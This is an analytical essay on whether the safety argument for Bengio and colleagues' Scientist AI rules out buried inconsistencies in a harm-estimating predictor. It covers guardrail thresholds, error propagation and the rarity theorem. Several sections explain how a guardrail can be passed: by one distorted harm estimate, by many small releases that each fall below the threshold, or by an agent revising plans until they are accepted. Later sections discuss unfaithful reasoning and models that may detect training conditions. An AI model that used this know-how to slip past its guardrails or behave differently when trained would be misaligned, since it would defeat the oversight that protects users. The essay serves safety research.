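The Scientist AI predictor could also inherit errors. It can answer a question directly or by averaging over several sets of intermediate statements. When it averages, a component that Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer proposes the statements, and the predictor assigns their probabilities. If one of those probabilities is wrong, the final answer will be wrong too, but it will still be consistent with the intermediate statements. The contradiction will lie further down, between the wrong probability and the evidence about that statement.

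### Wrong answers with supports that fit

The distortion can also start with the answer, and the answers around it are then adjusted to match. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found a simple version of this by asking models to compare two things, such as the locations of two places, and then asking the same question with the two swapped.

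Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 63% of 200 attempts. In one of these, its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Other models gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which date supported their answer.

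Each explanation looked reasonable alone, so a reader could see the conflict only by comparing the two. Across 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, this pattern appeared in 0.04% to 13% of question pairs, depending on the model. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that rewording a question might simply lead a model to recall different facts. But they also found signs of the preferred answer in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

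A tester needs only two questions to expose a conflict like this. But in the plant example, just one check in 1,023 fails, and the owners who rely on the answer of 0.90 have no reason to run that check.

### How an error travels

How much an inherited error matters depends on how the predictor combines its supporting answers. Suppose the answer W is a product of n links:

ln W = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

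An error in the logarithm of one link changes ln W by the same amount. If the predictor uses 0.9999 instead of 0.40 for day 700, its answer for the whole period is 2.5 times too high, whether the period has four days or a million. Errors in several links add up, which is why long chains fail the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

This makes many estimates of harm fragile, because serious harm often requires several things to go wrong. If a harm requires ten steps and the predictor understates the probability of one of them tenfold, its estimate of the harm's probability will be ten times too low.

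Averaging over m lines of evidence shrinks an error in one line to 1/m of its size. Suppose the Explainer proposes 20 sets of statements about a leak of patient records, and one set implies a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2. The average falls by only 0.0075. But if all 20 sets use the same distorted statement, each may be wrong by 0.15, in which case the average is also wrong by 0.15.

If people act only when an answer crosses a threshold, a small error matters only when the correct value is close to that threshold. Chan and Darwiche proved a limit on how far changing one probability in a Bayesian network can move an answer. If the probability belongs to a variable with two possible values and everything else is recalculated, the log-odds of any answer move by no more than the log-odds of the changed probability. The tampering example reaches this limit, since going from 0.02 to 0.036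 and from 0.50 to 0.65 both shift the log-odds by about 0.62. The same change lowered the probability of fire from 0.029 to 0.021, a log-odds shift of only about 0.33.

The theorem gives a minimum size for a harmful error. The table applies it to a guardrail that blocks anything with more than a 0.1 probability of harm and to a supporting answer whose correct value is 0.5.

| Correct probability of harm | Shift in log-odds needed to pass | How low the supporting answer must go, at least |
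|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 4.39 | 0.012 |

Ordinary noise is therefore dangerous mainly when a proposal is near the threshold. Such proposals may be common, though, if an AI agent keeps revising its plan until the guardrail accepts it. Several small errors can also have the same effect as a large one. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) points out that changing several numbers together can produce a required result while disturbing the overall distribution less than changing a single number would. By the theorem, nine errors of 0.1 could in principle produce the shift of 0.81 in the second row.

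The theorem gives no guarantee when the predictor answers a question directly instead of calculating the answer from its supporting answers. A direct answer can differ by any amount from what the supporting answers imply.

### Hidden flaws and very small risks

Chan and Darwiche note that probabilities close to 0 or 1 change little in absolute terms. A shift of 0.62 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.65, but raises 0.001 only to 0.0019. If the event is a disaster, this near doubling could matter a great deal.

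Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that the smallest risk estimates are also the ones that a hidden flaw can undermine most. An estimate holds only if the argument for it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported estimate. If the estimate had been 10%, the same doubts would hardly have changed it.

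One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They add that many flawed papers don't warrant retraction.

A second, independent argument would greatly reduce the risk. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk falls to about two in a billion. But two calculations by the same predictor aren't independent if they use the same distorted answers. A tester who has sampled only a small part of a long chain should therefore give little weight to the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

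### The two limits on the guardrail

An answer can cause harm simply because people react to it. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues gave the example of a forecast that changes the result of an election. Their 2026 design therefore treats the release of an answer as an action with consequences. The designers choose a harmful event, H, and the guardrail asks the predictor how likely H is if the system releases the answer and how likely it is if the system withholds it. The increase in the log-odds of harm is:

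Δ = logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold)

Here logit means log-odds, c is the context, and a negative result counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold the designers set. If α is 0.5, the guardrail withholds any answer that would multiply the odds of H by about 1.65 or more.

A second limit, A_safe, applies to the whole deployment. It limits how much the guarded system may raise the log-odds of H compared with a system that never answers, measured with the posterior instead of the predictor's own estimates. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if the increase is greater than A_safe. A program can apply α to each answer, but nobody can calculate exactly whether a deployment meets A_safe, because that requires the posterior.

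The comparison behind these thresholds assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, which would be false for an emergency warning, for example. The thresholds also miss some increases in very small probabilities, because Bengio and colleagues treat any probability below a set minimum as equal to that minimum, to keep the log-odds finite. If the minimum were one in a million, a rise from one in a billion to one in a million would count as no increase.

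### One false estimate

Consider a version of the hospital example in which patient records can also leak in other ways. The hospital asks whether a program will run on its network, and will install the program if the system tells it yes. The records have a 0.04 chance of leaking without the program and a 0.2 chance with it. The predictor gets the first number right but returns 0.05 for the second. With α at 0.5, this is enough to change the decision:

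| Source of the estimates | Chance of a leak if the system withholds the answer | Chance of a leak if it releases the answer | Increase in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.79 | Withhold |
| Distorted predictor | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.23 | Release |

The answer the hospital reads may be accurate, since the program will run. The error is in an estimate that only the guardrail uses. If A_safe is 1, this single release exceeds the limit for the whole deployment.

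The contradiction could be a long way from that estimate. If the predictor's answers about the program's flaws and the hospital's firewall fit the 0.05, the conflict might appear only in questions about how similar programs behaved elsewhere. Finding it could take millions of queries, while the harm takes one. (Bengio and colleagues' argument that dangerous predictors are rare concerns harms that need many false estimates or very large ones.)

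### Many releases that each pass

Harm can also build up from answers that each stay below α. Suppose H starts with a probability of 0.1% and each release raises its log-odds by 0.1, well below an α of 0.5. If the increases simply add up, the risk grows as follows:

| Number of releases | Total increase in log-odds | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 5 | 13% |
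| 70 | 7 | 52% |

If A_safe is 1, the system reaches that limit after ten releases, but the guardrail keeps accepting more. This can happen even if every estimate is correct, so no coherence check would reveal the problem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that α alone doesn't keep a deployment within A_safe, even with a perfect predictor. They treat staying within A_safe as a separate condition that designers have to check or assume for each deployment.

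In one of their examples, a mental-health chatbot gradually makes its users more vulnerable over many conversations, and the guardrail wrongly judges each of the important replies to be safe. But the same harm could build up even if the guardrail correctly judged that the replies each add very little to it.

The increases may also interact. Suppose two people each ask for a different half of the combination to a safe. Neither half is much use alone, so both answers could pass if the guardrail evaluates them separately. It could catch the second request if its input included the first, but Bengio and colleagues' definition makes the history of earlier queries optional.

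Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the releases, either equally or through a running budget. With an A_safe of 1 and 50 releases, each could add 0.02, which is smaller than the errors of current models. In Potash's tests, even the most coherent model had an average gap of 0.08 between its direct and implied answers. Some of that error might cancel when the guardrail subtracts one estimate from another, but nobody has measured how much.

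A distortion could easily go undetected in noise of this size. If each of the 50 releases really added 0.1 to the log-odds of H but the predictor put the increase at just under 0.02, each error would be about 0.08 and every release would pass. The log-odds would really rise by 5 in total, while the predictor's estimates would add up to only about 1.

A tester can look for this by asking about all 50 releases together. Suppose the tester measures each increase assuming that the system has made all the earlier releases and will make none of the later ones. The 50 increases then have to add up to the increase for the whole set, by the same cancellation as in the plant example. If the predictor's 50 increases add up to 1 but its increase for the whole set is 5, the tester has found the conflict with a few extra questions. If both are 1, the conflict must be elsewhere or absent. The guardrail's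 own increases don't have to add up this way, because its formula leaves the rule for all other queries unchanged, so designers would still have to work out how the increase for each release relates to the total.

### Checking the answers that matter most

Few answers affect decisions, so a tester could use most of its queries to check the ones that do. The guardrail's questions are easy to recognize because they are all about how likely H is if the system does or doesn't release something. Bengio and colleagues require training to give these questions a minimum share of its weight. If they made up one in a million of all queries but received 10% of the weight, they would count 100,000 times as much in training as they would if weighted by frequency alone.

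This testing is worthwhile because it would expose the more obvious conflicts and penalize errors in harm estimates during training. But the tester can't compare each estimate with the posterior, and has to rely on outside facts and the predictor's other answers.

A list of important questions would certainly include the owners' question about the plant. It wouldn't include the questions about days 699 and 700, where the one failing check is, because nobody makes a decision about those two days. To be sure of including those questions, the tester would have to add the questions beneath each important one, then the questions beneath those, until the list contained all 2,047.

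The tester can still save money by checking only the chains that support important decisions. At Potash's highest price, checking the full chains beneath 1,000 decisions like the owners' would cost about $90,000. That may be reasonable for a chemical company, but other decisions may depend on much longer chains.

Chan and Darwiche's method can sometimes shorten the list. It finds every number that could change a given result on its own, in about the time it takes to answer one query. In another version of the fire example, there is smoke but no report of people leaving, and the probability of fire is 0.25. Changing any one of five numbers could raise it to 0.5. Chan and Darwiche dismissed three of these changes as implausible, such as raising the initial probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.80. A tester could then concentrate on the other two numbers, the initial probability of fire and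 the probability of smoke without a fire.

The method needs a complete network with all its numbers filled in, which a tester with a limited budget may not have. It also helps less with a long product. A large enough error on any of the plant's 1,024 days could change the owners' decision, so the method alone would not rule out any day.

Choosing which questions belong on the list requires predicting which ones could lead to harm. The hospital asked only whether a program would run on its network. A tester who relied on the distorted predictor to pick the risky questions might leave that question off.

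## Does the safety argument for Scientist AI rule out buried inconsistencies?

The safety argument does not rule out buried inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor whose errors add up to serious harm, because such predictors are rare and training never rewards harm. This argument doesn't depend on a tester finding anything, but it is most convincing for harms that need many errors or very large ones. A buried inconsistency can accompany a harm that needs only one moderate error, on a question that rarely comes up in training.

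Bengio and colleagues posted the argument in June 2026 and revised it in July. LawZero presented it as a "formal safety case", but only part of it is formal. The paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow from its definitions and requirements. It argues informally for other claims, including that dangerous predictors are rare.

### Training that never rewards consequences

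A forecaster with influence can make a forecast come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian player at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Developers who rewarded a predictor whenever its published forecasts came true could be rewarding it for causing the outcomes it predicted.

The Scientist AI design removes that reward by scoring the predictor only against the posterior for a fixed dataset. Developers may not choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after they released each version's answers. They can add those events to the dataset for a later run, but only as ordinary observations. Bengio told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the predictor isn't trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

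The formal version of this rule is called consequence-invariance. Two futures can be swapped if they share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, such as a coin landing heads or tails. An objective is consequence-invariant if swapping two such futures in every question the predictor might receive never changes the score. An objective that favored a predictor because its answers led to heads would fail, since the swap would make it favor tails. Bengio and colleagues prove that these swaps do not affect the posterior's own answers.

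They don't require the same of the trained predictor, which can still make lopsided errors. The flaw in the chemical plant example is therefore still possible, since a predictor could learn from ordinary accident records to ignore the restart, without anyone rewarding it for an accident.

### What the Explainer adds

The Explainer proposes the intermediate statements that the predictor averages over. During training, when a record shows that somebody made a claim, these statements must include one about whether the claim is true. If a maintenance firm declared a reactor safe to restart, for example, the predictor has to estimate the probability that the reactor was safe as well as the probability that the firm would say so. Training then adjusts these probabilities according to how well they explain the records.

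This is the basis for the claim that a false reassurance can't be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion without being penalized. Suppose the predictor reaches a falsely low estimate of harm through a chain of statements. If the statements don't support the estimate, the probabilities are inconsistent, and the objective penalizes the inconsistency. If they do support it, at least one of them must be wrong, and the objective penalizes that error.

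The claim seems right, but the penalty can be very small. In the plant example the violations always add up to 0.92, yet training penalizes them only when it compares the predictor's answer for days 699 and 700 combined against its answers for each day separately. The Explainer may not prompt that comparison. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth. If it never proposed the restart as a relevant fact in questions about long periods, training would do little to connect the two sets of answers.

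Current models, which haven't had this training, gain little from working through intermediate statements. In Potash's tests, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

### The theorem

The main safety result, Theorem 5.26, compares trained predictors with random ones. A neural network starts with random parameters, so before training its answers are arbitrary. Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which is their score on the training objective (zero for the posterior, higher for worse predictors). For a chosen harm and a chosen limit A_safe on how much a deployment may raise its log-odds, they define two numbers:

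- **R_shell** is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones, in whichever band has the largest share.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because, after training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't be higher.

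All the difficulty therefore lies in the two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, but if it were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative. We couldn't estimate R_shell for the bands that matter most by drawing random networks, because a random network would almost never have a loss as low as a trained one's.

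The theorem also classifies predictors by the harm they would cause, not by their coherence. A perfectly coherent predictor can be dangerous if it describes a false, safer world, and a predictor that contradicts itself only about the plant's canteens isn't dangerous. This is a strength because an argument that dangerous predictors are rare would still hold if every coherence test missed the flaw. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argued that predictors with goals of their own occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

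### Ten thousand errors or one habit

Bengio and colleagues return to the mental-health chatbot, now with a predictor as its guardrail, to show why dangerous predictors should be rare. If the harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, the guardrail must make 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

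They point out that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share could be far larger. For example, a predictor that missed any harm that builds up gradually would misjudge many replies for the same reason. If one in a million predictors in the band had this flaw, and the flaw was enough to produce all 10,000 errors, R_shell would be at least one in a million. The distorted rules in the plant and prime-factor examples are similar, since each is short and produces many wrong answers.

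Potash's results give some support to the idea that errors are scattered, since the gaps mostly varied from question to question instead of consistently going in the same direction. But a bias limited to one kind of question, such as those about gradual harm, would barely affect an average over all questions.

### What one flaw costs in training

The training objective is an average over queries, and each query's weight is the probability that training selects it. Bengio and colleagues don't specify the penalty for a single wrong answer. With the usual logarithmic penalty, answering q when the posterior is p costs

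D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose the predictor answers 0.999 where 0.4 is right, a slightly less extreme error than the one it makes about days 699 and 700. The penalty is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.999) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.001), or 3.47 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is severe for one answer. The penalty for answering 0.51 where 0.50 is right is only 0.0002 nats.

The flaw adds 3.47 nats times the query's weight to the overall loss, or about 0.0000000035 nats if the weight is one in a billion. Answering 0.51 instead of 0.50 on every query would add about 58,000 times as much. With a weight of one in a billion, a training run that drew a trillion queries would reach the flawed answer about 1,000 times. If the weight were one in 10¹⁵, the run would probably never reach it.

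*TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety training for chat models, proves an extreme version of this. In its proof, the loss depends only on a model's replies to a finite set of prompts. An attacker opens with a message longer than any of those prompts, so the conversation never matches one. Two models can then behave identically on every training prompt, and so have the same loss, while one gives the attacker only safe replies and the other gives only unsafe ones. The proof shows that both models exist, but not that training would produce the unsafe one. The Scientist AI objective avoids this problem in theory because it reaches zero only when every answer is right, but training can sample only some of the queries.

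A neural network doesn't store each answer separately, though, so corrections to other answers may remove the flaw. If the predictor ignored restarts at every plant, training would penalize it for all of them, and the combined weight might be large. A rule limited to one plant would avoid most of these penalties, but the rarity argument has some force here because few predictors should contain such a specific exception by chance.

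### Does extra training on safety questions solve this?

Bengio and colleagues protect against neglected questions mainly by reserving a minimum share of training weight for the guardrail's questions about harm. They call this safety-query coverage (Requirement 5.17), and it includes every query whose release could change the probability of the harm. Because the coverage applies to the harmful answer itself, the objective should penalize an estimate that understates the chance of a leak, even when every nearby coherence check passes.

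However, the minimum share applies to the whole group of questions, not to each one. If the group receives 10% of the weight and contains a billion questions, the average question has one ten-billionth of the weight. The hospital error, an estimate of 0.05 where 0.2 is right, has a penalty of 0.14 nats, so at that weight it would add about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ to the loss. More than a billion queries might affect a broad harm such as "many people die".

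These questions also have no known correct answers to train on, because they are about what would happen if the system released or withheld an answer, and in most cases it has done neither. Training has to infer the posterior from the dataset and the predictor's other answers. If all the answers near the harm estimate have shifted to agree with it, triggering the penalty may be as hard as finding the one check that fails. Bengio and colleagues set out what the objective has to achieve but don't give a practical way to compute it, so it isn't clear how serious this problem would be.

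### How many errors, and how large?

Bengio and colleagues also give a geometric argument that R_shell is small. In the simplest case, Lemma B.5, they represent a predictor's deviations from the posterior as a vector with d coordinates, roughly one for each query. All vectors in a loss band have the same length, and all directions are equally likely. Harm occurs only if m particular coordinates make up at least a share v of the vector's squared length. On average, those coordinates make up a share of m/d.

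If only one of a million queries matters, that query accounts on average for one millionth of a predictor's total squared error. The lemma limits the proportion of dangerous predictors to at most exp[−(d/2) × D(v ‖ m/d)], where d is the number of queries, m is the number that matter, v is the share of the error that must fall on those m queries to cause harm, and D is the same formula as the logarithmic penalty. In this example, the limit is effectively zero if harm requires a share of one half, but about 0.0009 if it requires a share of only 0.00001.

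The lemma contains a mistake, because the two arguments of D are in the wrong order. It also gives the exact distribution, according to which the second proportion is about 0.0016, above the supposed limit of 0.0009. The standard derivation leads to D(m/d ‖ v), which gives a valid limit of 0.035. The table shows both versions for d = 1,000,000:

| Errors needed (m) | Share of squared error required (v) | Limit as printed | Corrected limit |
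|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10^−1,349,485 | 10^−150,512 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3 × 10^−31 | 3 × 10^−15 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 2 × 10^−305 | 3 × 10^−146 |

The correction doesn't affect the general argument. A harm that needs one enormous error is practically impossible in this model, and so is one that needs 100 moderately large errors. In the last three rows, each important query needs a squared error ten times the average, so its error is about 3.2 times the typical size. A single error that large isn't rare, although only about half of them would understate the harm. If any one of several errors would be enough, Bengio and colleagues' more detailed bound multiplies the limit by the number of possibilities.

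The rarity of a particular error therefore depends on how accurate the predictor is overall. The hospital error is 1.56 in log-odds. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by an average of 0.34 log-odds, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 0.73. If these errors followed a bell curve, as errors in the lemma almost exactly do, GPT's estimate of a given harm would be too low by at least 1.56 about once in 8,000 times, and Gemini's about once in 23. These figures are rough, because Potash didn't ask about harm and some of the errors came from turning words like "usually" into numbers. A predictor with a typical error of 0.1 would almost never be off by 1.56, so greater accuracy would make the rarity argument much stronger.

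The lemma also assumes that the objective penalizes errors equally in every direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that the bound could fail if harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, where even a large error barely raises the loss. Errors on a rarely trained query lie in a flat direction because, for small errors, the penalty is roughly proportional to the query's weight times the square of the error. At a given loss, the answer to a query with a ten-thousandth of the average weight can therefore be wrong by about 100 times the typical amount.

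By the same calculation, safety-query coverage could help. A harm question with 10,000 times the average weight would typically have only a hundredth of the error of a question with average weight. The coverage requirement would be a strong protection if every question that mattered got the extra weight and the predictor could learn the right answers in training.

### Could training favor a flaw by accident?

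Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because nothing that guides training identifies which predictors are dangerous. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the network, uses information such as the size of each error and the direction that would reduce it. Training could raise the share of dangerous predictors within a band only if this information happened to correlate with danger.

That is a good reason to doubt that training would search for a harmful plan, but it gives less protection against shortcuts. Using average accident rates for long periods is simple and usually accurate, so training may well favor it. Suppose one in a billion random predictors in a band used this shortcut and one in 100 trained ones did. Training would then have made the shortcut ten million times as common without any signal about harm. If the shortcut alone made a predictor dangerous, C_bad could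 be around ten million.

Ordinary training does produce narrow, stable errors. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most of Potash's questions but consistently wrong on a few, including some that gave every number. These errors resemble a buried flaw, though there is no sign that they served any purpose.

A predictor might also depend on a condition that always holds in training. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while a certain condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, a procedure that trains a system to be safe also trains it to be saferous.

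The Scientist AI design includes some protection against this. Its prior is meant to favor simple explanations, and "safe" is simpler than "saferous". Bengio and colleagues also require predictions about the future to use the same causal mechanisms as the past. But these measures determine what the posterior is, and a network that only approximates the posterior could still come to depend on the condition.

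Dropout might be one such condition. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and developers normally turn it off afterward. LawZero describes on its research page an experiment in which Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues either masked some of a language model's internal activity at one sentence, as dropout does, or added random noise there. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model could use dropout as a sign that it is being trained, but they didn't show that any model behaves differently because of it. They also used existing language models rather than a Scientist AI predictor.

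### Replies and criticism

Bengio and colleagues address the worry about a single flaw by limiting their argument to harms that require many guardrail errors or very large ones. The hospital leak may not be such a harm. The theorem still applies to it, but R_shell might not be small.

The safety argument also includes a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As training continues, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded deployment should become as safe as the posterior's, which is assumed to be within A_safe. At zero loss, every answer would match the posterior and no inconsistency could remain. But no real training run reaches zero loss, and after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries.

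Eliciting latent knowledge is the related problem of getting a system to report what it has internally worked out. The Explainer helps because it has to put its reasons into words. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could contain information it can't express as statements, and that some process inside it could give mostly coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a dangerous process would either show up in the explanations or require a coordinated pattern of errors with a high loss. The claim about high loss is doubtful for a buried flaw, because an error on a query that rarely comes up in training adds almost nothing to the loss.

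Most outside criticism has concerned other parts of the project. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, objects that if asked how to cure cancer, the system might recommend building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to catch answers like that. The post also argues that nobody can learn the correct causal model of the world without acting in it or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects.

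The objection about causes is relevant because the guardrail relies on predictions of what releasing an answer would cause. If the data can't settle what those effects would be, a correct posterior will be uncertain about them, and a cautious guardrail will withhold more answers. The uncertainty would make the system less useful, but it wouldn't make the system's answers contradict one another.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory and who worry that it will arrive too late. Neither these critics nor the forum post addresses the theorem's two numbers.

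LawZero agrees that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing, and Bengio and colleagues suggest how to start. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The safety argument doesn't require anyone to find buried flaws, but researchers running this test would have to, because recognizing a dangerous predictor means finding its false estimates of harm without knowing the posterior.
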